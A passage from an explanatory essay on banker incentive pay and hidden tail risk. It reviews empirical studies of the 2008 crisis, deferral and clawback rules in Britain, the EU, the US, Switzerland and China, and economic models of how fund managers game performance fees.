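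The estimates are probably low because Bebchuk and colleagues counted undisclosed bonuses as zero and valued some of Lehman's starting stakes at later, higher prices. But individual gains within those totals varied widely. Fuld made a net gain of about $222 million, while Cayne gained only about $28 million on a starting stake of $360 million. Cayne had sold 2.7 million shares and kept 5.7 million, so he doesn't seem to have been trying to get out.

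The study disproves the claim that these executives lost everything, and with it the argument that they can't have had an incentive to take excessive risks. As its three authors acknowledge, it does not show that the incentive changed what the executives did. Their net gain over nine years also doesn't show that the gamble was worth taking. That would depend on what they would have earned by running a safer bank, and they would plainly have been much richer if their firms had survived. The study also covers only two firms, both of which failed. Executives at banks that survived the crisis may have cashed out just as much.

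### Comparing pay across banks

In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) studied 95 American banks with combined assets of about $12 trillion. They compared each chief executive's stake at the end of 2006 with the bank's performance through 2008. If bad incentives caused the losses, banks whose chief executives had more to lose along with their shareholders should have done better.

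Banks whose chief executives had more to gain or lose from the share price did no better in the crisis, and on some measures they did worse. The main measure was how many dollars the chief executive stood to gain or lose when the share price moved. A one-standard-deviation increase in that amount was associated with share returns 9.6 percentage points lower during the crisis and a return on equity 10.5 points lower in 2008. Banks that paid more in stock options or cash bonuses did not do worse. Chief executives did not sell off their shares as the crisis approached. The median chief executive held shares and options worth more than eight times his total pay for 2006, and chief executives generally bore the losses on their holdings.

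Fahlenbrach and Stulz think the most likely explanation is that chief executives wrongly believed the risks they took were good for shareholders. This fits the UBS case well. Their study mostly covers different years from that of Bebchuk and colleagues, which helps explain why the two seem to contradict each other. Fahlenbrach and Stulz looked for unusual selling in 2007 and 2008, when a chief executive who foresaw the crash would have sold. Bebchuk and colleagues counted routine sales from 2000 onwards, which executives could make without foreseeing a crash. An executive who sold some shares every year could therefore have had a reason to favour short-term results and still have been badly surprised by the crash.

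The study also assumes that good incentives align a chief executive's interests with those of shareholders, which is a poor standard for banks. Bank shareholders have limited liability too, and most of a bank's money is borrowed, so others can bear much of a large loss. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets, $95 of debt and $5 of shareholders' money. It can make a bet that gains $1 with a probability of 95% and loses $25 otherwise. The bet loses 30 cents on average, but shareholders gain 70 cents on average because they can lose only their $5, while others absorb the remaining $20. A chief executive whose interests matched theirs perfectly would take the bet. The finding that larger stakes went with worse results is therefore poor evidence that incentives were harmless, since those stakes may have encouraged chief executives to take risks that shareholders were happy with.

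A chief executive's large stake in 2006 may also have been a result of risk-taking rather than a cause. The stake was worth more if the bank's shares had risen a lot, and they may have risen because the bank had been taking the risks that later hurt it. The sample also covers 95 banks but only one crisis, and the same banks might have looked very successful if house prices had held up for two more years.

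Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman studied the level of executive pay instead of the stake. They took the part of pay at American financial firms that firm size does not explain, and compared it with how risky the firm was. Fahlenbrach and Stulz cite a 2009 draft of the study as finding that the two were related. *Yesterday's Heroes*, the version published in 2015, argues that this need not mean that high pay caused the risk. Some firms are in riskier businesses, and an executive who has to keep much of her wealth in such a firm's shares will want more pay to make up for it. Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman used share-price risk from years earlier as a proxy for this built-in risk, and found that it predicted higher pay. Pay and risk can therefore be correlated even when nobody's contract is badly designed.

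None of these studies covers the people who bought the securities. Efing, Hau, Kampkötter and Steinbrecher (2015) came closer in *Incentive Pay and Bank Risk-Taking*, which uses payroll records from Austrian, German and Swiss banks. At 66 banks, they compared trading income with how much of the pay of treasury, capital markets and investment banking staff came from bonuses. Banks that relied more on bonuses had higher but more volatile trading income, especially from 2003 to 2007. Banks with volatile trading businesses might simply need to pay larger bonuses, so the economists also used bonuses in unrelated divisions, such as retail banking, to predict the traders' bonuses, and they found the same pattern.

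This is probably the best statistical evidence that bonuses for staff below top management affected risk, but the volatility of trading income is a poor measure of hidden tail risk. UBS's super senior tranches produced small, steady profits until 2007, so a bank holding many of them would have had low volatility in the years when it was most exposed.

### Did mortgage bankers see the crash coming?

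*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) instead examines what bankers believed about the housing market by looking at their own home purchases. A trader who knew that the market was about to collapse might go on buying mortgage securities for the bonus, but she would have no reason to buy herself a second home.

The researchers took their sample from the public list of people attending the securitization industry's largest conference in 2006. Most were vice presidents and managing directors, senior enough to make decisions about mortgage securities but below the top executives. The researchers traced their home purchases and sales through public records and compared them with those of stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and lawyers who did not specialise in property. The analysts worked for similar firms and probably had similar bonuses to spend, so comparing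 them with the mortgage bankers helps to show whether the bankers' home purchases and sales simply reflected their wealth.

From 2004 to 2006 the mortgage bankers increased their exposure to housing, mainly by buying second homes or moving to more expensive ones, and they did not sell before the crash. The difference from the comparison groups, analysts and lawyers, was larger in Southern California than around New York. Prices in Los Angeles rose by more than 170% from 2000 to their peak in 2006 and then fell by over 40%. Overall, the bankers' housing investments did significantly worse than those of the comparison groups, and those at firms whose shares later collapsed did particularly badly. Many of the homes the bankers had bought at the peak went back on the market in 2007 to 2009, which suggests that they had also expected their high incomes to last.

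Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* (2013) called the study's premise "somewhat flimsy". Its example was the founder of Magnetar, a hedge fund known for betting against mortgage securities, who owned a mansion. People buy houses to live in and to show off, and someone who has made millions by betting on a crash can afford to lose some of it on a house. This objection is fair for any one banker but weaker against the study, which compared groups of well-paid people and concentrated on second homes and upgrades. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not tell whether the bankers had hedged, for instance by betting against housing shares.

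A more important limit is that the house purchases test only whether bankers thought a crash was likely and imminent, and tail risk can be serious when a crash is neither. A trader in 2005 who put the chance of a national housing crash at 3% a year might well still have bought a beach house if she wanted one. But that 3% would have been an excellent reason not to hold $50 billion of super senior tranches for a margin of a fraction of a percent. The purchases are therefore strong evidence against the idea that bankers knew a crash was coming, but much weaker evidence on whether they knew they were selling insurance too cheaply.

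In an early draft of *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) wrote that their results cast doubt on the popular view that bad incentives had led bankers to knowingly ignore the danger. They were more cautious in the published version, where they called for adding beliefs to the incentives explanation and stressed that the two are not mutually exclusive. The draft also reported that property lawyers had done better with their own homes than securitization managers had. This challenges the view that the bubble was impossible to see, although it might only reflect the lawyers' experience with house sales.

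### Separating bad incentives from bad beliefs

A banker who understands the risk and takes it for the bonus should sell her shares when she can, avoid the assets she buys for the bank, and perhaps discourage questions. If she is sincerely wrong about the risk, she should treat her own money much as she treats the bank's. Nearly all the evidence on this favours sincere error. Chief executives kept their shares, mortgage bankers bought houses, and UBS's managers wanted more super senior tranches in the spring of 2007.

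Pay could still have mattered, because it also affects whether people bother to find out that they are wrong. Suppose the sincere manager from the first section runs a $100 million fund. She thinks the losing strategy has a 1-in-1,000 chance of crashing each month, when the true chance is 1 in 100, and she could discover this by doing some work.

| Expected pay over one year | Losing strategy, if she is right | Losing strategy, if she is wrong | Sound strategy |
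|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of gains only | $1.2 million | $1.1 million | $0.8 million |
| 20% of gains and losses | $1.1 million | −$0.25 million | $0.7 million |

If she shares only in gains, the losing strategy pays her best whether she is right or wrong about it, so she has no financial reason to learn the truth. If she also shared in losses, learning the truth would make her switch strategies and would be worth almost $1 million to her in a single year. The ordinary contract therefore leaves her honestly mistaken for longer. A researcher who studied her house purchases would correctly find that she did not know the strategy was a losing one, but might wrongly conclude that her pay had nothing to do with her mistake.

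Something like this may have happened at UBS. Its data systems held too little information about the quality and age of the loans behind its securities, and for years nobody whose bonus depended on CDO revenue had much to gain by demanding more. Promotion could have the same effect. If a bank promotes the people who make the most money in a boom, it will tend to promote those who sincerely think house prices can't fall everywhere at once.

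The existing data can't separate these possibilities. They show what bankers did with their own wealth, but not what they would have believed under a different contract. A proper test would compare traders with the same information and the same job but different pay, ideally through several crises. The studies above all cover the same crisis, and most banks entered it with broadly similar contracts. Governments later regulated bankers' pay without knowing how much of the damage pay had caused. Bebchuk and colleagues thought this uncertainty did not matter much, since a contract that rewards hidden tail risk is worth fixing even if the last disaster was an honest mistake.

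## Deferral and clawback rules and how they have been used

An employer that awards a bonus for a period without a crash can delay payment for a few years and take the money back if the gains turn out to have been false. In September 2009 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, asked large banks everywhere to do both. The FSB (2009) described pay as "one factor among many" behind the financial crisis, but called for immediate action.

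The standards recommend that banks defer 40% to 60% of the bonuses of people who can put the bank at risk, and more than 60% for the most senior, for at least three years. More than half of a bonus should be in shares or something similar. Deferred pay "vests" when it becomes the employee's own. If the bank or her part of it loses money before then, she should lose some or all of what has not vested. She should also promise not to insure herself against such a cut. The standards have no legal force, so their effect depends on how each country has written them into its own rules.

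Lawyers distinguish between malus, which cancels deferred pay before the bank pays it, and clawback, which recovers pay the employee already has. Newspapers often use "clawback" for both, as do the FSB standards.

### One bonus under the British rules

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, applies its pay rules to "material risk takers", mainly senior managers, traders and others whose decisions can seriously affect a bank. The PRA loosened these rules in October 2025 (*PS21/25*, 2025).

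Suppose a senior manager earns a bonus of £1 million. The bank must defer 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of the rest, which comes to £264,000 + £204,000 = £468,000. This can vest at £117,000 a year over four years. At least half of the whole bonus must be in shares or similar instruments, but the bank may now put nearly all of those in the deferred part. The manager can therefore receive £500,000 in cash straight away, plus £32,000 in shares that she must keep for a year.

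The table compares this with the minimum requirements that used to apply to the highest-paid senior managers.

| £1 million bonus | Before October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash at once | £200,000 | up to £500,000 |
| Shares at once, kept for a year | £200,000 | as little as £32,000 |
| Deferred | £600,000 | £468,000 |
| When the deferred part vests | years 3 to 7 | years 1 to 4 |
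| How long clawback remains possible | 7 to 10 years | 7 to 10 years |

If a large loss is discovered two and a half years after the award, the bank can now cancel at most £234,000 of this bonus, because the other half of the deferred part has already vested. Under the old rules it could have cancelled £600,000. To recover money that has already vested, the bank must use clawback, which means persuading or suing someone who may have spent it.

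The bank can also cancel unvested pay from other years. Just after each award, a manager who earns £1 million every year has about £1.2 million of unvested pay at stake, compared with £3 million under the old rules.

Deferred shares lose value along with the bank, without anyone having to decide who was to blame. So do bonuses paid in bail-in debt, meaning bonds that the authorities can write down or convert into shares when a bank is failing. Credit Suisse paid senior staff partly in awards tied to such bonds. On 19 March 2023 the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, ordered the bank to write the bonds down. The next day, according to finews.asia's *What the AT1 Ruling Reveals About the Credit Suisse Rescue*, the bank asked FINMA to confirm that the order did not cover the staff awards. The awards still became worthless. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that the write-down of the bonds had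 been unlawful.

### Who decides, and on what grounds

In Britain the bank decides whether to cut an employee's pay, usually through its board's pay committee. The PRA expects the bank's risk, compliance, legal and audit staff to supply the facts, and the employee to have a chance to answer. The bank should stop all of the employee's awards from vesting during an investigation, then explain any cut in writing.

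The PRA's rulebook gives three minimum grounds for malus: reasonable evidence of misbehaviour or material error, a material failure of risk management, and a material downturn in the results of the bank or the business unit. Only the first two are grounds for clawback, which matters for tail risk. Suppose a trader openly sells puts, within her limits and with her manager's approval, and then loses heavily in a crash. The bank can cancel her unvested bonuses because of the loss alone. To recover what it has already paid her, it would have to show that she made a material error or that its risk management failed. A bank that had approved the position might be reluctant to argue either.

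"Reasonable evidence" is a fairly low standard. Besides the person at fault, banks should consider cuts for people who ought to have noticed the problem, the senior staff responsible for the area, and anyone in a control function that failed. When setting the amount, they should consider the financial loss, any fines, and the harm to customers and to the bank's reputation.

### Why Britain shortened the wait

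The PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority first proposed cutting the seven-year deferral period to five years, then settled on four after a consultation that drew twenty responses. Their main reasons were that most other countries require less, that long deferral made it harder for British banks to attract staff, and that a single period for everyone is simpler. They also hope that banks will move pay from salaries into bonuses, which would put more of it at risk and make it easier to cut costs in a downturn.

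They cite the PRA's own analysis of how long it took people to discover the bad results of risk-taking in recent years. About 70% came to light within four years, but less than half within three. This counted against one respondent's request for a three-year period.

This is weak evidence on tail risk, because the analysis covers only failures that someone has discovered and leaves out every position that has not yet crashed. The number of failures discovered in time is also a poor guide to the money involved if failures that take longer to discover tend to be larger. In the running example, a crash follows within four years of a given bonus only 38% of the time, and within seven years 57% of the time.

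The regulators accept that more problems may emerge after deferral has ended. They are relying on freezing awards, applying malus to pay from other years, and clawback, whose time limits they did not change. Senior managers are subject to clawback for seven years, or ten if an investigation is still open. Banks can also defer pay for longer than the minimum, though competition for staff gives them little reason to.

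The EU now has stricter deferral rules than Britain for the most senior bankers. Its Capital Requirements Directive requires banks to defer at least 40% of a material risk taker's bonus, or 60% if the bonus is particularly large, for at least four years. The minimum is five years for senior management at large banks. Banks must pay at least half the bonus in shares or other instruments, and the whole bonus must be subject to malus or clawback, but the directive sets no separate clawback period. An amending directive that applied from January 2026 kept these deferral periods.

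The EU also caps bonuses at the level of fixed pay, or twice that if shareholders agree. Britain dropped its version of the cap in October 2023.

### The American rule that six agencies never finished

In 2010, the US Congress ordered a rule on bankers' pay, but regulators have still not finalised it. The requirement is in Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American law passed in response to the financial crisis, and covers financial institutions with at least $1 billion in assets. According to the SEC's *Incentive-Based Compensation Arrangements* (2016), six agencies must jointly prohibit pay arrangements that encourage inappropriate risks, either because the pay is excessive or because the arrangement could lead to a material financial loss.

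The deadline was April 2011. The agencies published a proposal that year and a tougher one in 2016, but finalised neither. The second would have required the largest banks to defer 60% of their senior executives' annual bonuses for four years, and to keep the right to claw back pay for seven years after it vested in cases of misconduct.

Four of the six agencies proposed the 2016 text again in May 2024. The Federal Reserve and the SEC did not join them, and the chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) said the proposal would go no further without all six, according to the banking trade publication ABA Banking Journal (2024). That March, Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, had told a congressional hearing, "I would like to understand the problem we're solving", according to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024). The FDIC withdrew its support for the proposal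 in March 2025 (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). By September, the SEC's published agenda listed the rule only as a long-term item, as the blog post *Reg Flex Agenda* (2025) noted.

Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), recommended in February 2025 that the agencies finish the rule, and all six agreed. But updates to the GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2025) show that no agency had published anything new by March 2026. The SEC said that it could not act alone and considered the matter closed for now. The housing finance regulator was ready to resume work once all the others were. Part of the problem is that some agency leaders want general principles and others want specific requirements.

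The GAO wrote its report because three large banks, including Silicon Valley Bank, failed in early 2023. From January 2021 to March 2023, their top executives received about $130 million in stock awards and disposed of shares worth about $214 million. One bank paid bonuses to executives on the day it failed. Executive pay at the failed banks was ordinary. A median of 86% of it depended on performance, compared with 83% at eight similar banks, and all the pay packages included features meant to discourage excessive risk. At two of the failed banks, executives disposed of more than $17 million of shares in the last quarter before the failures. That was about the same as in the first quarter of the previous year, so there is no obvious sign that they were rushing to get rid of shares before the banks failed.

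Supervisors can also act without a rule. From 2017 to 2022 they examined executive pay at 15 of the 21 large banks in the GAO's review and raised ten formal concerns at eight of them. One bank's parent company was still working to fix one of these concerns when the bank failed.

The Senate Banking Committee responded to the failures with a bill that would have let the FDIC recover pay from the executives of failed banks. The committee approved it 21 to 2 in June 2023, but it did not become law in that Congress.

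### A clawback rule for accounting errors

The United States has a mandatory clawback rule for listed companies of every kind, which the SEC (2022) adopted in October 2022. A company that has to restate its accounts must work out what bonuses its current and former executive officers would have earned on the corrected figures over the previous three financial years, and recover any excess.

The SEC's clawback rule applies without proof of fault. HSF Kramer's *The SEC adopts incentive based compensation clawback rule* (2022) contrasts this with section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an older provision that applies only when misconduct caused the accounting error. The new rule also covers smaller corrections, which accountants call "little r" restatements.

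The rule applies only when a company restates its accounts, so it does not cover a tail loss that was reported correctly. Suppose a bank sells crash insurance for three years and correctly reports the premiums as income. In the fourth year the market crashes, and the bank correctly reports an enormous loss. It has nothing to restate, so its executives keep their bonuses for the first three years. The rule would probably not have applied to Silicon Valley Bank either, because the bank had disclosed the fall in the market value of its bonds and did not restate its accounts. The rule also excludes traders and other employees below executive officer.

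The rule is still in force. On 13 November 2026 the SEC proposed to simplify what companies must publish about executive pay, including clawbacks. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) does not include the requirement to recover the money among the regulations it would amend. Most companies would have to report the pay of only two executives instead of five or more, so outsiders would find it harder to study pay the way Bebchuk and colleagues did for Bear Stearns and Lehman. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) notes that the existing disclosure requirements apply until the SEC adopts a final version.

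### What banks have actually taken back

JPMorgan's "London Whale" loss of 2012 is the best-known case involving something like hidden tail risk. London traders in the bank's investment office had, among other things, sold enormous amounts of insurance against corporate defaults, and they lost about $6.2 billion. JPMorgan took back roughly two years' total pay from each person in London it held responsible. Ina Drew, who ran the office, volunteered to return a comparable amount. The board halved chief executive Jamie Dimon's pay for 2012, to $11.5 million.

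JPMorgan also had to correct its accounts for one quarter because the traders had overvalued their positions. The SEC's clawback rule would not have applied to those traders even if it had existed then.

To meet sales targets, Wells Fargo employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In 2016 and 2017 the board took about $69 million from chief executive John Stumpf and $67 million from Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the retail bank. Wells Fargo had already paid out only about $28 million of this. The rest was shares and options that the two had not yet cashed in.

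Goldman Sachs helped the Malaysian state fund 1MDB sell $6.5 billion of bonds, and thieves took about $4.5 billion from the fund. The bank paid $2.9 billion in a 2020 settlement with American authorities. According to Bilanz's *Nun will der Bund den Bankern an die Boni* (2026), it then cut bonuses by $174 million, or 6% of the settlement, including some it had already paid. About $67 million came from the outstanding bonuses of those who led the bank at the time, including former chief executive Lloyd Blankfein.

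Chinese banks, by contrast, disclose many small recoveries. China's banking regulator told banks in 2010 to defer at least 40% of the bonuses of key staff for at least three years, and in 2021 it asked them to set up procedures for getting money back. China Merchants Bank's annual report for 2023 records recoveries of about 43 million yuan in some 4,400 cases. The average of roughly 10,000 yuan ($1,400) per case looks more like routine discipline than a response to disastrous trades.

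In the three American cases, someone had broken rules, misreported values or ignored warnings. None of the banks recovered pay simply because a properly approved position had made a large loss. Malus and clawback are now widely seen as tools against misconduct, and a later FSB report recommends them for that purpose.

### Credit Suisse and the need to prove fault

The Swiss government came closer to cutting pay because of the outcome alone. Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023 after a series of scandals, and UBS took it over with the help of state-backed loans. The finance ministry (Eidgenössisches Finanzdepartement) then ordered cuts to the bonuses that Credit Suisse still owed its top three levels of management. Executive board members lost everything outstanding, the level below them lost half, and the next level lost a quarter, according to the ministry's factsheet, *Massnahmen des Bundesrates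 zu variablen Vergütungen Credit Suisse / UBS*.

The order covered bonuses that the bank had promised by the end of 2022 but not paid by 21 March 2023, along with some later ones, according to the text reproduced in a judgment of Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2025). Around 1,000 people stood to lose money. *Swiss Government Cuts Credit Suisse Bonuses* (Markets Media, 2023) reported that the bank also had to examine whether it could recover bonuses it had already paid.

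Twelve managers appealed together, and in March 2025 the court ruled that the cuts were unlawful. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht's press release, *Keine Boni-Kürzungen bei ehemaligen CS Managern* (2025), announced the ruling that May. According to Deccan Herald's *Swiss court rules that Credit Suisse bonus cuts were unlawful*, the court held that the bonuses were binding claims under an employment contract, which the constitutional guarantee of property protects. The size of each cut had depended on rank. Swissinfo reported the court's finding that neither the ministry nor UBS could show that any of the twelve had caused excessive risks and endangered the bank through wrongful conduct.

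Ten days after the press release, the Federal Department of Finance's *Variable remuneration at Credit Suisse* (2025) announced the ministry's appeal to the Federal Supreme Court.

The ruling concerned a government order, so it does not stop banks from using malus under their own contracts, but it shows why the wording of those contracts matters. The PRA wants British contracts to state that a bonus is discretionary and depends on lasting results, which makes it harder for employees to argue that the money was already theirs. Switzerland had no statute on bonuses, only a FINMA circular with ten general principles, when the finance ministry (Eidgenössisches Finanzdepartement) wrote its factsheet *Boni*. In September 2026 Bilanz reported that the government was planning a law under which FINMA could force banks to cancel or even recover bonuses, though it expected true clawbacks to remain difficult.

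It would also have been hard to prove that any of the people who built up UBS's mortgage positions were at fault for the losses of 2007 and 2008, because they seem to have trusted the bank's risk controls.

### Leavers, new employers and tax

Bankers often change jobs. When a banker resigns, her bank usually cancels her deferred pay, and her new employer may "buy out" the lost bonus by promising her the same amount. Without further rules, this would protect her deferred pay from losses that surface later at her old bank, because the old bank would have nothing left to cancel and the new one would have little reason to punish her for them.

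Britain closed this gap with rules described in HSF Kramer's *UK PRA crack down on buy out awards* (2016). The old employer provides a statement of what the employee is forfeiting and the malus and clawback terms that applied. If the old employer later finds the employee at fault, it can send the new employer a reduction notice, which the new employer must carry out. The replacement award may vest no faster than the original. These rules bind only firms that the PRA regulates, and since December 2023 they have exempted small banks. They generally do not cover a trader who moves to a hedge fund or to a bank in New York.

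Clawback can also apply to people who have left a bank and whose bonuses were not bought out, so British banks have to keep records of former employees' bonuses. The PRA lets the bank judge whether pursuing a former employee is reasonable.

Tax makes repayment more painful, because employees may have to return money they never took home. The SEC's rule requires companies to calculate the amount before tax. An executive who received a $1 million bonus and paid 40% of it in tax took home $600,000, but if the corrected accounts show that she should have received nothing, she owes the company the full $1 million. She has to seek the other $400,000 from the tax authorities herself. In Britain, Julian Martin repaid £162,500 of a £250,000 signing bonus to his former employer and had to go to a tribunal to establish whether he could claim tax relief. In 2014 the Upper Tribunal agreed that he could,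 by treating the repayment as negative earnings.

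## Whether deferral, clawback or inspection of positions stops the gaming

Suppose the manager of the losing strategy earns a bonus for her first year but forfeits it if a crash comes by month 60. Her chance of keeping it falls from 89% to 55%. The table shows how this changes her expected bonus, assuming she runs a $100 million fund, gets 20% of the first year's gains, and can lose the deferred money only through a crash.

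| Year-one bonus stays at risk until | Chance of no crash by then | Losing strategy throughout | Losing strategy in year one only | Sound strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | 89% | $1.11 million | $1.11 million | $0.79 million |
| Month 36 | 70% | $0.87 million | $1.11 million | $0.79 million |
| Month 60 | 55% | $0.68 million | $1.11 million | $0.79 million |
| Month 120 | 30% | $0.37 million | $1.11 million | $0.79 million |

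Deferral can help if she has to stay with one strategy, because she then does better with the sound one as long as the bonus stays at risk for about 46 months or more. But she can usually switch. The puts that Lo's imaginary fund sold expire within three months, so if she stops selling them at the end of year one, waiting provides no more evidence of the risk she took that year, and she keeps the bonus 89% of the time however long it is deferred.

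Deferral works better when the position lasts, since a loan made in year one can still default in year five. In the UBS example, a desk reported seven years of expected profit on the first day. If the bank had paid bonuses only as the income arrived, it would still have held most of the bonus money for the 2005 and 2006 trades when the tranches collapsed.

Deferred bonuses also accumulate, so a successful manager has more to lose in a crash. Running the losing strategy for one more year adds about $0.32 million to her expected bonus but carries an 11% chance of a crash. Once she has about $2.8 million of earlier bonuses at stake, a little over two good years' worth, the sound strategy pays her better. Deferral restrains newcomers least because they have no earlier bonuses to lose.

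### Why pay cannot separate skill from imitation

Foster and Young distinguish alignment, which means getting a manager to act in her investors' interests, from separation, which means designing a contract that skilled managers accept and unskilled ones refuse. The table above concerns only alignment, because it is based on a manager who has a sound strategy available. An unskilled manager has nothing better to offer than the index, and investors won't pay high fees for that.

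*Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) concludes that postponed bonuses and clawbacks still give unskilled managers ample scope to imitate skilled ones, and that no contract based on returns alone can separate the two. This follows from the imitation theorem, because an unskilled manager has a 74% chance of matching a record of 3% a year above the benchmark for ten years, and a contract that rewards a skilled manager for that record must also reward an unskilled manager who matches it.

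In their earlier working paper, Foster and Young examined the obvious remedies, including a contract that pays nothing until year ten and then gives the manager 20% of the fund's gain over its benchmark. If the benchmark doubles over the decade, the imitator still has a 74% chance of collecting $13.8 million on a $100 million fund, and starting the fund costs him almost nothing.

*The Limits to Compensation in the Financial Sector* (Noe and Young, 2012) describes a bank trader called McCoy, who holds $500 million in the S&P 500. Much like Oz, he sells options once a year that have a 5% chance of wiping him out. In a good year he beats the index by 5%, and his bonus is 20% of that gain, or about $5 million.

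Now suppose the bank pays McCoy a single bonus after five years. He has a 77% chance of getting that far without a crash, and by then his gain over the market has compounded to 28%. His bonus is about 5.6% of the starting fund, compared with a total of 5% for five yearly bonuses on the same starting sum. After allowing for the chance of a crash, both arrangements are worth about 4.3% of the fund to him, so deferral delays his pay but barely changes its expected value.

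Some banks have proposed paying bonuses in contingent convertible bonds, which turn into shares if the bank's capital falls too low. Noe and Young object that bonds with a higher risk of conversion also pay more interest, which makes up for the risk. Let *p* be the yearly probability of a crash that wipes out the bonds. A gamble at fair odds earns *p*/(1 − *p*) in a good year, so a 10% bonus is 0.10 × *p*/(1 − *p*), and it rises with the risk. One might reply that if the risk is hidden, the interest will be too low to compensate for it. But even if the interest ignored the risk completely, the bonus would be worth

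0.10 × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*) = 0.10*p*,

which still rises with *p*.

### Why penalties drive off the skilled as well

Foster and Young think penalties are the most satisfactory remedy in theory. A penalty is enforceable only if the manager puts money in escrow, where a third party holds it until the contract ends. But a skilled manager could have invested that money herself.

If the skilled manager of a $100 million fund is certain to beat the benchmark by 3% a year for ten years, her 20% fee on the total gain is $6.9 million, leaving interest aside. Each dollar in escrow costs her the 34 cents she would have made by investing it. An imitator gives up nothing by leaving money in escrow, but he has a 26% chance of losing it.

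| Gain or loss in $ million | $15 million in escrow | $25 million in escrow |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled manager's fee | +6.9 | +6.9 |
| Gains she misses on the escrow money | −5.2 | −8.6 |
| **Skilled manager's total** | **+1.7** | **−1.7** |
| Imitator's expected fee | +5.1 | +5.1 |
| His expected loss of escrow money | −3.8 | −6.4 |
| **Imitator's expected total** | **+1.3** | **−1.3** |

Both would accept $15 million and refuse $25 million, and for both the limit is $20 million. This is no coincidence. Let *f* be the fee, *d* the deposit, and *X* the factor by which the skilled manager beats the benchmark over the whole period. She accepts the contract if

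*f* > *d*(*X* − 1).

The imitator succeeds with probability 1/*X*, so he accepts if

*f*/*X* > *d*(1 − 1/*X*).

Multiplying his condition by *X* gives hers.

The investors could let her keep the deposit in the fund, where it would earn her full return. But then the imitator could do the same, and since he bets at fair odds, his deposit would lose nothing on average.

### How much depends on the assumptions

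The imitator needs to get a fair price for the options he sells. If trading costs him 1% a year, he must aim for about 4% to show 3%, which lowers his chance of lasting ten years from 74% to 67%. That would hardly deter him. Index puts have often sold for more than their fair value, which makes the imitation easier.

The result on penalties also assumes that the imitator cares only about the average payoff and that the skilled manager never fails. With a $19 million escrow, the skilled manager would gain $0.3 million for certain, while the imitator would gain slightly on average but have a 26% chance of losing $19 million. Many imitators would turn that down. A penalty can therefore screen out people who fear losses, but investors would have to know a lot about the manager's skill to set it in the right range. Real skilled managers also have bad luck, and might refuse the escrow for the same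 reason as the imitator.

Noe and Young write that only severe personal penalties work. A ban or a prison sentence ties up no capital, so a manager who was sure to succeed would lose nothing by accepting the threat. But no penalty will deter an unskilled manager who believes in his own skill, because he doesn't expect to suffer it.

The most important assumption is that investors see only returns. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* concludes that postponed bonuses and clawbacks would need to be combined with transparency about positions and strategies. Without that transparency, investors learn very slowly whether a manager is talented. Noe and Young imagine an investor who starts with even odds that a manager is talented, then sees him beat the market by 8% every year. She needs about 38 years of returns to be 95% sure, the solution to 1.08^*t* = 19, where *t* is the number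 of years.

### Contracts with movable payment dates

Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, are more optimistic that pay can prevent gambling, partly because they address an easier problem. They want to stop a manager who may have real skill from gambling when she runs out of good ideas, which is closer to aligning a manager's incentives than to separating skilled managers from unskilled ones.

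In the model, investors infer a fund manager's skill from her returns and give her more money when they think she is skilled. She can secretly add any bet at fair odds to her portfolio. In a simplified version, her best choice is to sell disaster insurance and mix random noise into the premiums so that investors can't recognise them. She is more likely to gamble if she is impatient, if she could profitably manage a much larger fund, or if skilled managers earn high returns for each unit of risk, which makes investors react strongly to good returns. "Fallen stars", managers who showed early promise and then disappointed, are especially likely to gamble.

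Makarov and Plantin's contract defers a manager's pay to dates that depend on her cumulative performance, and adjusts the promised amount so that she never does better by leaving. It works because a gamble can improve her reputation only until her true skill shows. This is consistent with Foster and Young's theorem, since an imitator's chance of survival shrinks towards zero as the record lengthens. But it shrinks slowly, and someone faking 5% a year still has a 38% chance of lasting twenty years. The employer would therefore have to be able to hold back pay for a very long time. Unlike the contract, a rule such as Britain's four-year minimum sets the same schedule for good and bad records.

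Hedge funds already use high-water marks, and the evidence on them is mixed. Makarov and Plantin find that a high-water mark gives the manager no reason to gamble if investors keep the same amount in the fund whatever happens. If investors chase returns, as real ones do, it generally fails to stop her gambling. *The Role of High-water Marks in Hedge Fund Compensation* (2006), which uses data on 5,699 hedge funds, argues that high-water marks make it costlier for poor managers to enter the business. That would help separate good managers from poor ones, but a manager who can close her fund after a crash and open another escapes much of the cost.

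### When compulsory deferral backfires

In the cases so far, the investor or employer wanted less risk than the manager took. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) considers banks whose shareholders want more risk than is good for society, because they expect a government bailout and can therefore borrow cheaply. These shareholders write pay contracts that encourage risk. If a regulator requires deferral, they still want the risk and can change salaries or bonus sizes to get it.

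Deferral makes incentive pay more expensive, so it acts like a tax on shareholders. Its effect on risk depends on whether it adds more to the cost of careful or careless management. Suppose a bank has to spend $10 million on pay to get careful risk management, but only $6 million if it settles for carelessness. If a deferral rule adds $3 million to the first amount and $1 million to the second, carelessness saves the bank $6 million instead of $4 million, and the bank may choose more of it.

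In Hoffmann and colleagues' model, moderate deferral reliably reduces risk only when employees have well-paid offers elsewhere. For other employees, its effect depends on how quickly the consequences of their decisions come to light. Very long deferral, far beyond what the bank would have chosen, always increases risk. A regulator would need to know all this for each group of staff, and at Barclays alone the British rules covered 1,746 people in 2020.

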